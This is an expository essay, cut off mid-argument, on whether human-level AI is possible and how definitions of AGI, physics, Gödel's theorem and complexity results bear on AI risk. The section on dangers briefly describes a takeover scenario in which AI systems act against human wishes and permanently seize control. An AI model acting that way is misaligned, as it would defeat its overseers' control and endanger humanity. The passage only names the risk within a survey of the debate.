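# Whether human-level AI can be built, and how the answer shapes views of AI risk

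## What "human-level AI" and "possible" mean in this dispute

Human-level AI, more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an artificial system that can do the full range of cognitive work that humans can do, including reasoning, learning, remembering, planning and using language. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a system. Some believe a permanent barrier rules it out and conclude that scenarios in which machines take control from humanity are nonsense. Others see hard unsolved problems but know of none that must remain unsolved, so they take at least some of those scenarios seriously.

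Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, claim that "no machine will ever achieve" AGI. Earlier the same year, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) answered yes in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They write that "by reasonable standards" there are already "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). The two sides disagree partly about machines, but much of the gap comes from what each means by "human-level" and "possible".

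### Three definitions of human-level AI

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 conference paper that was soon forgotten. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase and suggested it to the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who wanted a name to distinguish broad systems from programs that handle one narrow task (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Nobody specified how good the broad systems had to be, at what, or compared with whom.

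Some definitions compare machines with people on cognitive tasks. Legg calls AGI an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", and Kahn asks which things and which people this means. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to answer both questions. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of statistical work on ability tests. It takes ten broad abilities from the theory: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% is AGI.

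OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia that stops it storing new memories. The total also weights all abilities equally, and others might choose different weights. In March 2026 Legg and other DeepMind researchers proposed a similar scheme with a different standard. A system would have to do at least as well as the median adult on every one of ten faculties, with the median taken from a sample of people with at least secondary schooling.

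OpenAI's charter defines AGI by work rather than cognition, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kahn also cites a report that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft equated AGI with technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. This objection defeats a profit test but is weaker against the charter, because a product can make a lot of money without outperforming humans at most valuable work.

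[Correction to the last sentence above: it should read "That is fatal to a profit test but less so to the charter, which asks for most valuable work and not merely for a lot of money."]

A system could also meet the performance definition without meeting the work definition. Much paid work is physical, and a system with an educated adult's cognitive abilities but no hands could not do it. Many jobs also require specialist know-how, and no single educated adult has all of it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

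Other authors call a system human-level only if, beyond producing the right output, it has a mind like a human's. They require that it understand what it is doing, or understand itself, or think in something like the way people do. Goertzel's early definition partly reflected this view, since it required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". Marcus's main complaint in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Chen and colleagues, is that benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) fail to capture generality, which better tests could in theory fix. But he also distinguishes "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence" from intelligence itself, and if that distinction is about what goes on inside the machine, no score can settle which of the two a machine has. Whether a machine could match human performance without a mind is a separate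 question.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than any of these. It means an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Hendrycks and colleagues list it separately from AGI and place Recursive AI between the two. Recursive AI could do all AI research and development without human input, which might lead to superintelligence. Kahn notes that people often conflate AGI and superintelligence in public discussion.

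### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Some months earlier, according to R&D World, he had described himself as "70 to 80% there". When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this reply as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term.

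Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He did, since Astra was trained on Nvidia's chips, but an incentive does not make a claim false. The more serious problem, which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) identifies, is that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

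Huang had made a similar claim in March, that time with a definition of AGI. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. In the same conversation, he said there was zero chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia. His claim that AGI exists is therefore fairly weak, because the definition sets a low bar.

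Whether Astra counts as AGI likewise depends on the definition. If AGI means doing better than most people on many cognitive tasks, there is a strong case that Astra qualifies, and Chen and colleagues had already concluded that its predecessors did. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester, also accepts the label, with the reservation stated in its title.

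If AGI means the full range of cognitive work, the case is much weaker. High marks in mathematics or programming don't show that a system can store new memories over weeks, and Hendrycks and colleagues considered the lack of that ability perhaps the most significant bottleneck. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn in unfamiliar puzzle environments, called Astra the best model it had ever tested. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also quotes the foundation as saying "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because closed puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Marcus was harsher, and thought Astra might satisfy one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Forrester objects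 that several of those criteria describe something closer to superintelligence, and if that is right, failing them is weak evidence that Astra isn't AGI.

The evidence suggests that Astra does not meet the economic definition. It scored 41.4% on a test of multistep business workflows, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Live Science. The test is only a stand-in for the labour market, but a system that outperforms people at most valuable work would be expected to score higher. None of these results settles the question for someone whose definition requires a humanlike mind.

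*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) carries out this exercise more systematically. It sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as an achievement, and adds a sceptical position that gives no yes-or-no answer. Against each of these, it tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim satisfied only the definitions based on task performance. It did not satisfy those based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles or efficiency in learning new skills, and it could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve only moderate trust. The more durable finding is that a phrase such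 as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions, and those choices largely determine the answer.

People who agree on a definition of human-level AI can still disagree about whether it already exists and whether it is possible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 online poll of 103 AI researchers, who were all given the same definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and 3.9% thought nobody could achieve it. The sample is too small to tell how common either opinion is in the field.

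### Possible in principle, feasible, and soon

"Possible" causes as much confusion as "human-level". Something is possible in principle if no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out. A thoroughly shuffled pack of cards, for example, could come out in perfect order, suit by suit, but this is extremely unlikely because the pack has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders.

Something is feasible if people can achieve it with data, computing power, methods and time that they can obtain. For example, building a house on an empty plot is feasible because builders know how to do it and can buy the materials. The word "soon" adds a deadline. Whether the house is ready by Christmas depends on money, weather and the builder, and missing that deadline is not evidence that the house can't be built.

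Landgrebe and Smith argue mostly that AGI is infeasible, although their phrase "mathematically impossible" sounds like a denial that it is possible in principle. They claim that nobody will ever obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to reproduce the workings of a brain, not that a computer could never do so if somebody had them. Pointing out that brains obey the laws of physics therefore does not answer them, because a system can obey those laws even if nobody can ever obtain its equations. Equally, their argument needs more than the observation that nobody has the equations today.

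Many of the best-known disputes about AGI are only about whether it will come soon. Inc. Russia reports that Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November 2026, and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may come as early as 2027. Marcus, by contrast, thinks society has placed "truly massive bets" on the mistaken premise that AGI is close. He recommends hybrid designs made of specialised parts instead of ever larger language models, and doubts that AGI is the right goal for now. His position differs from Landgrebe and Smith's, though people call all three sceptics. *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote, judged a score of 100% unlikely within a year of its publication in October 2025 and left the longer run open.

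### Permanent and unspecified barriers

A permanent barrier is an obstacle that no amount of data, computing power, ingenuity or time will remove. An unspecified barrier is one that is apparent from the failures of present systems, but nobody can say exactly what would overcome it or prove that nothing could.

To establish a permanent barrier to human-level AI, a person has to name something that human-level performance requires, show that humans have it, and show that no machine could acquire it, including machines of designs that nobody has thought of yet. If human-level performance does not require it, engineers can do without it. If humans lack it too, its absence does not prevent intelligence. A proof that covers only language models does not rule out other kinds of machine.

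Landgrebe and Smith try to define both terms. In their account, human-level AI must be able to cope with open-ended situations whose statistical patterns keep changing. They say human brains respond adequately to such situations without preparation, but people cannot create mathematics that captures these situations well enough to program a machine. They call their thesis "modal and universal", meaning that it concerns what can ever happen and covers every machine. They also accept the awkward consequence that flawed benchmarks and failed models, even decades of them, cannot prove it, since those are facts about particular systems. A single machine that did the full range of human cognitive work would refute it.

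An unspecified barrier is far easier to establish, because it requires only a failure that persists across systems and that no known method fixes. Hendrycks and colleagues listed several candidates in 2025, including abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, memory for spatial layout, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and continual learning. They treated these as problems that developers would have to solve and did not argue that any of them was insoluble.

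The weaker claim also supports a weaker conclusion. Even if nobody knows how to make a machine that learns continually, someone may eventually find a way. The obstacle could also be permanent, even if no one has proved it. A person who holds the unclear-barrier view is therefore committed to being uncertain about whether AGI can be built, and the failure of the impossibility proofs does not justify treating it as inevitable.

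### The dangers in question

The AI risks that people connect with this dispute fall under misuse, accident and takeover. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which relays interviews from the magazine *WIRED*, gives examples of the first two. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, worries that people could use AI to help develop dangerous pathogens, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor thinks it could give cyberattackers a temporary advantage over defenders. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute fears catastrophic accidents if operators bring unreliable AI models into nuclear facilities. In a takeover, AI systems acting against human wishes permanently take control from humanity or destroy it. That would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Landgrebe and Smith's charge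 of hyperbole is about takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues give separate definitions of an AI that can engineer and produce pandemic pathogens and one that can conduct cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

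## The argument that nothing in principle rules out human-level AI

The usual argument that human-level AI is possible in principle starts from the human brain, since brains already do human cognitive work. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer with enough memory and time can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes.
3. A computer that simulated a brain closely enough could do the cognitive work that the brain does.

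If all three are true, some computer could do the full range of human cognitive work, though it might have to be enormous and very slow. Landgrebe and Smith accept the premise that the brain is physical, and call their own position a version of strict materialism. The premise about universal computers needs more defence, because it goes well beyond anything Turing claimed when he invented the idea of such a machine.

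### From algorithms to physics

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a person could follow without any insight, such as long multiplication. In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. One such machine, the universal Turing machine, can do the job of any other if that machine's rules are written on its tape. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is that the universal machine can carry out every algorithm, including those nobody has discovered yet. Because "algorithm" was an informal idea, Turing could not prove this and had to rely on what he called "appeals to intuition", as Nielsen recounts in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (2015).

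The thesis applies to brains only if they work by carrying out algorithms, and many sceptics deny that they do. According to the philosopher John Searle (2002), the thought that the brain might be a universal Turing machine thrilled a generation of young AI researchers.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, including any object that people can experiment on. By "perfectly simulate" he meant that some program makes the computer respond to every input just as the real system would. The computer must also work by "finite means", so each step involves only a finite part of it and follows a rule that someone could write down in full. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. If it is true, it applies to brains whether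 or not thinking is an algorithm.

An ordinary Turing machine cannot meet this standard in classical physics. A pendulum can start its swing from any point in a continuous range, and there are more such points than there are finite inputs to a Turing machine. Deutsch therefore designed a universal quantum computer and argued that nothing physicists knew about the forces of nature ruled out its being able to simulate every real finite system. But AI does not require perfect simulation. Drinking a cup of coffee slightly changes a person's brain without making them less intelligent, so a good approximation should be enough. Nielsen restates the principle to require only approximation to any desired degree.

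Even in that form the principle is a conjecture. Nielsen reported in 2015 that nobody had derived it from the laws of physics, partly because physicists don't have all the laws. They cannot yet combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so it is unclear whether a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole. By then the physicist John Preskill and his collaborators had worked out how quantum computers could efficiently simulate several simple quantum field theories, but not the full Standard Model of particle physics. Deutsch compares his principle to the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute either principle, but physicists would have to give up either one if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He adds that it is logically possible for a physical device to compute things no Turing machine can.

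For AI, these gaps matter only if thinking depends on physics that computers cannot simulate, and conditions in the brain are very different from those near a black hole. Landgrebe and Smith object more broadly that the models of modern physics are very incomplete and mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. This is a criticism of existing models, and it does not identify anything in the brain that a computer could not simulate.

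### Emulation, evolution and defeaters

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turns the in-principle argument into a prediction. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and brain emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (within centuries), and that emulating it will produce AI. He concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be AI before long.

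Critics have attacked each step. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem in logic that humans are more than machines. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers replies to Penrose that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain uses some quantum process that no algorithm can capture, engineers could build a device that uses it too. With this reply, the argument still supports the conclusion that people can build something with human-level intelligence, but it no longer shows that a digital computer would be enough. He answers Searle and Block by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

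The objection he takes most seriously is that something non-physical, which nobody can reproduce, affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

Chalmers also argues from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is stronger than the one from emulation in one respect, because evolution produced intelligence without using the equations of a brain, but it is weaker in others. Chalmers acknowledges that evolution may have needed an enormously complicated history or a great deal of luck. The human case is a poor guide to how much luck, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution succeeded. Evolution also produced intelligence in living organisms, so its success is not direct evidence about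 computers.

Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity to create intelligent systems. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, such as people losing interest in building AI or governments enforcing a ban on it. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. Prinz (2013) points out that the likelihood of Chalmers's conclusion therefore depends on how likely defeaters are, and the argument gives little information about that.

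However, the qualification covers only defeaters, which stop people from using a capacity they have. Landgrebe and Smith deny that people have the capacity, or ever will, so they reject the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers admits that the distinction is not sharp, since a severe shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity.

Chalmers argues that once human-level AI exists, people would soon improve whatever method produced it, which would yield machines more intelligent than any human, and that those machines would design better ones until there was superintelligence. Brain emulation does not fit this first step well, because copying a person's brain more accurately would not make the copy more intelligent than the person. The second step assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design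 intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to this. A 10% improvement might lead to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on.

### What a neural network can represent

Defenders of AI also appeal to a result about neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems. George Cybenko proved a version of it, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function *f*, meaning a rule that turns input numbers into output numbers without sudden jumps. Restrict the inputs to a closed, bounded region and choose a margin of error ε, as small as you like. By the universal approximation theorem, there is a network whose output *g(x)* differs from *f(x)* by less than ε everywhere in that region. It needs only one layer of units between input and output, and has the form

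*g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)*

Here *A* and *b* weight and shift the inputs, σ is the response curve every unit applies, and *C* weights the results and adds them up. Roughly, each unit contributes a simple bend, and enough bends can follow a complicated curve. The response curve cannot be a polynomial. If every unit squared its input, for example, the sum would be a quadratic however many units the network had.

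So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from what people perceive and remember to what they do, some network can approximate it as closely as desired. But the theorem guarantees only that this network exists. Training adjusts the numbers in *A*, *b* and *C* little by little to fit a finite set of examples, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this process will find the right ones.

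Landgrebe and Smith raise this point and two others. The theorem concerns a fixed function, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is a stable mapping at all. This objection is partly answerable, because a person's past can be one of the inputs, so behaviour that changes with experience can still be a function. Their other objection is more serious. The theorem covers only a bounded region, and a network that fits *f* almost perfectly inside it can be wildly wrong outside it, while people constantly meet situations unlike any before. Still, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem shows that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", so they have to argue that nobody can specify the right function or train a network to learn it.

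### The equations nobody has

Their main objection to the argument from physics, that nobody can obtain a brain's equations and starting conditions, is similar. In quantum mechanics, the operator *U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)* converts a closed system's starting state into its state after a time *t*. The constant ħ is known, but the Hamiltonian *H*, which encodes the energies and forces within the system, is different for every system. Applying the formula to a brain would require writing down *H* and measuring the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. A brain also constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so it isn't a closed system, and the calculation would have to include the surroundings too.

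This is a convincing objection to copying a brain particle by particle. Even if each particle had only two possible states, an ordinary computer would need 2^(10^26) numbers to store a general quantum state of the brain, and that figure has about 3 × 10^25 digits. But the amount of storage needed doesn't affect whether the copy is possible in principle, and Chalmers's version of emulation is far less demanding. It might work neuron by neuron, and a brain has only about 10^11 neurons.

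Whether neurons are the right level of detail is unknown. The philosopher Jerry Fodor observed that nobody knows, in even a single case, what pattern of neural connections corresponds to a given thought or piece of knowledge. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Jerry Fodor Quotes*, he added that nobody can inspect the connections in a brain and work out whether its owner knows algebra or speaks English. This does not rule out emulation, since someone can photocopy a page of Greek without knowing any Greek. But it makes emulation harder to plan, because researchers don't know which details of a brain they can safely leave out.

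Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open environment. This seems too high a standard, because the person whose brain was simulated could not predict the environment either and still managed to function in it.

### Birds and aircraft

Human-level AI might not require a copy of a brain. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a critique of Landgrebe and Smith's book, distinguishes simulating a behaviour from emulating it. One system simulates another's behaviour if it gets the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also gets them in the same way, perhaps down to the same algorithm. For example, two programs that sort the same list of names by quite different methods simulate each other's behaviour without emulating it. Landgrebe and Smith assume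 that only a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system could produce human-level intelligence. Rapaport replies that there is no generic brain to copy, and that human intelligence covers a range, so a machine only has to get within that range.

The standard comparison is with flight. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) repeats a classic AI textbook's point that early attempts to fly imitated flying animals, and that people succeeded only after they gave this up and used the propeller, which no animal has. The comparison shows that engineers don't always have to copy nature's mechanism, but it is less useful for judging how much of nature's performance they can match. An aircraft flies faster than a pigeon but can't land on a twig or feed itself. On the definition that requires the full range of cognitive work, building human-level AI is more like building a machine that can do everything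 a pigeon does.

Giving up the copy also loses the guarantee of success in the argument from physics. That guarantee depends on the computer reproducing a brain, since a good enough copy of a brain will behave like one. Nobody can make the measurements such a copy requires, so engineers can only pursue machines that work differently, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### From possible to feasible

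The argument does succeed against the comparison Landgrebe and Smith draw in their book between human-level AI and a perpetual-motion machine. Rapaport answers it by quoting the AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who say that well-established physical laws count against perpetual motion, while human-level AI "appears by all known science to be quite possible". Rapaport concludes that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that nobody currently knows how to model a brain, not that doing so is logically impossible. Unless the brain relies on something that no artefact could reproduce, human-level AI is possible in principle.

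Many experts also think that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median estimate of the probability that they are possible was 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. However, consciousness is different from human-level intelligence, and the survey shows only what experts believe about barriers, not whether any exist.

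Possibility in principle is also a very weak claim. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, treats AI as the search for the best program that a given computer can run. AI is then "by definition possible", because a computer with *k* bits of storage has 2^*k* programs and one of them must be at least as good as the rest. But with one kilobyte of storage, the number of programs has more than 2,400 digits, so nobody could try them all. The best one might also be nowhere near human level. In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam wondered whether the "in principle" question was really the important one to discuss.

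The argument from physics would be just as strong if the first human-level machine were a thousand years away, so judgements about feasibility and dates depend on other evidence. In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He was cautious because, judging from the history of AI research, he thought the main bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

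## Proposed mathematical proofs that it cannot be built

A mathematical proof, unlike a forecast, could show that no future method will ever produce human-level AI. Critics of AI have proposed two kinds of proof. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that mathematicians can do something no computer can, however long it runs. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that some program could think like a person, but claim that nobody could find it by training on data because the search would take impossibly long.

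### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and inference rules explicit enough that a computer could check every step of a proof and list the system's theorems one by one. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

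Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that some statements about numbers are also statements about proofs. For any such system F, he could then construct a statement G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. Suppose F did prove G. Then F could also prove, using that proof's code number, that a proof of G exists. This is equivalent to proving that G is false, so F would contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is true. This reasoning can be carried out within F, so if F could prove its own consistency, it could also prove G. A consistent F therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

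Lucas in 1961, and Penrose in books of 1989 and 1994, turned this into an argument about minds. In outline it runs:

1. Suppose that some machine F can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician can know that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, then G is true and F cannot prove it.
4. The mathematician can therefore establish G, and F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

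The conclusion is that no machine matches the mathematician. More memory or speed would not help, because the argument applies to every F. Adding G to the axioms would not help either, since the enlarged system has its own Gödel statement.

Penrose then argued that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He therefore rejects a premise of the argument from physics, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows human thought to be a computation in some sense, but not one that a Turing machine could carry out. The argument still has supporters. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) lists it among the increasingly serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

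### Can people know that they are consistent?

The second premise is the weak one, because experts have misjudged the consistency of systems much simpler than a mathematician's mind. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a formal system with a handful of axioms as a foundation for arithmetic. In 1902, when the second volume of his work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system contained a contradiction. A machine that matched a mathematician might be as complicated as a brain, which would make its consistency correspondingly harder to judge.

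Turing answered the argument in 1950, eleven years before Lucas published his version. He agreed that every machine has such limits, but replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of them and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that someone who outdoes one machine has not outdone all machines, because another machine may answer a question the first could not. For example, a machine with G among its axioms can prove G in one line.

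Lucas and Penrose can reply that a mathematician could also defeat the second machine. But the mathematician would have to know that the second machine is consistent, so the reply uses the disputed premise again. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) write in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that the core objection in the literature is that humans cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound.

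Chalmers made a stronger criticism in a 1995 review of Penrose's second book. He argued that being certain of one's own soundness leads to a contradiction, whether or not one is a machine. In a simplified version of the argument, let S be the statement "Anna does not believe S", constructed by Gödel's method so that it is a proper statement and not a play on words. Suppose Anna is certain that everything she believes is true. She can reason that if she believed S, then S would be true, and so she would not believe it. She concludes that she does not believe S. But that is what S states, so she has proved S and now believes it, which contradicts her conclusion.

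The problem comes from Anna's certainty about her own reliability, and since none of these steps mentions a machine, it would arise even if her mind were not one. Löb's theorem is a formal counterpart. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises it as the result that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. If people have the same limitation, the second premise is false and the argument fails.

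In a passage quoted in *Paradigms for computation*, Penrose concludes that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure" to find mathematical truth. This leaves open two possibilities. A brain could run a sound procedure that nobody can recognise as sound, or it could run a slightly unsound one, which would explain why mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose considered both possibilities and found them implausible, but a proof that machines can't match people would have to rule them out.

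It is also unclear how much a machine would lose if Lucas and Penrose were right. The theorem guarantees only that the machine would fail to prove a long, contrived statement about its own program. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, and no adult has needed to prove the Gödel statement of their own brain. Lucas and Penrose would say that the failure is a symptom of a broader lack of understanding. They may be right, but Gödel's theorem doesn't show how much ordinary work depends on that understanding.

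### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The computer scientists Panigrahy and Sharan use Gödel's method to prove a narrower result, that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. They consider systems that take a problem and either answer it or abstain. Such a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, however often it abstains. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has at least some chance of solving any problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

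One of their examples is checking whether a computer program always finishes or can run forever. Let A be the AI system, and let Q be a program that runs A on Q's own code. If A's verdict is that Q finishes, Q loops forever. If A gives any other verdict or abstains, Q stops at once.

The answer that Q finishes would therefore be wrong, so an accurate A never gives it. This means that Q always finishes. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that Q finishes, but A can never give that answer.

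This short version assumes that A always finishes and never makes random choices. The full proof drops both assumptions by having the program check a written record of A's calculations instead of running A. Panigrahy and Sharan prove the same result for planning and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. They also prove a similar limitation for systems that give calibrated probabilities, where about 70% of the programs given a 70% chance of finishing do finish.

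The theorem's definitions are much stricter than the ordinary meanings of the words. A system that makes one mistake in a billion answers is not accurate in this sense, and neither is any human being. The theorem therefore does not rule out human-level AI, since a machine could reason as well as people do and still sometimes be wrong.

The definition of human-level reasoning is equally strict. The system has to match people on every problem, including problems built from its own code. No person could pass a test like that. Suppose Anna never gives a wrong answer but may decline to answer, and someone asks her, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "no", she is wrong, because she has just answered "no". She therefore never says "no", which makes "no" the right answer. Her friends can give that answer if they trust her, but she can't, and this doesn't make them more intelligent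 than her.

The friends' advantage is that they are not Anna, and a machine can have the same advantage. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could, like a human, prove that Q finishes. A itself could report, without contradiction, that Q finishes if A is accurate. The human proof also depends on assuming that A is accurate. If people assume this only because A has passed many tests, they may be wrong, and then their proof fails.

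Panigrahy and Sharan show that if an AI system never errs and people know this, it cannot match them on every problem. They state that they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every AI system, which was the aim of Lucas and Penrose. Brcic and Yampolskiy similarly conclude from their survey that the theorems in Gödel's tradition rule out 100% guarantees of security. These limits on assurance would apply just as much to an AI system that had already reached human level.

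### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a second kind of proof, which does not depend on what people can know about themselves. They assume that computationalism is true, so some algorithm behaves like a person. Quoting Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", they ask whether anyone could find that algorithm in practice.

Their answer uses computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². If every method needs something like 2^*n* steps, the problem is intractable. When *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2^*n* is about 10^30. A computer that performed a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to complete 10^30 steps.

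Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. The engineer can draw as many examples as desired from a distribution *D* of human behaviour. Each example is a pair consisting of a situation *s* and something that a person might do in it, both written as strings of zeros and ones. Here *n* is the maximum length of the string that describes a situation. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K*, the available memory, whose algorithm *A* satisfies

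*Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)*

for situations drawn at random from *D*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B_s* is the set of those that a human might show in situation *s*. The fraction |*B_s*|/|*B*| is therefore the chance that a random guess is human-like. The engineer only has to beat that chance by a small margin ε(*n*), and only has to find such an algorithm with some small probability δ(*n*). Both quantities may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by a fixed power of *n*.

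This standard is extremely low. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and a person might show any of eight of them in each situation. A random guess then succeeds 0.78% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², the engineer needs an algorithm that succeeds 0.79% of the time, and is allowed to fail to find it on most attempts.

The other conditions are also more favourable than those real engineers face. The data contain no errors, noise or bias. Dr Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including methods not yet invented, and knows that a suitable algorithm exists. The algorithm may even be quick to run, so that the only difficulty is finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for companies that train on text scraped from the internet.

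To prove that it is intractable, they use a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Imagine a source that produces random strings of *n* digits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Somebody guarantees that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of length at most *k* gives the right label every time.
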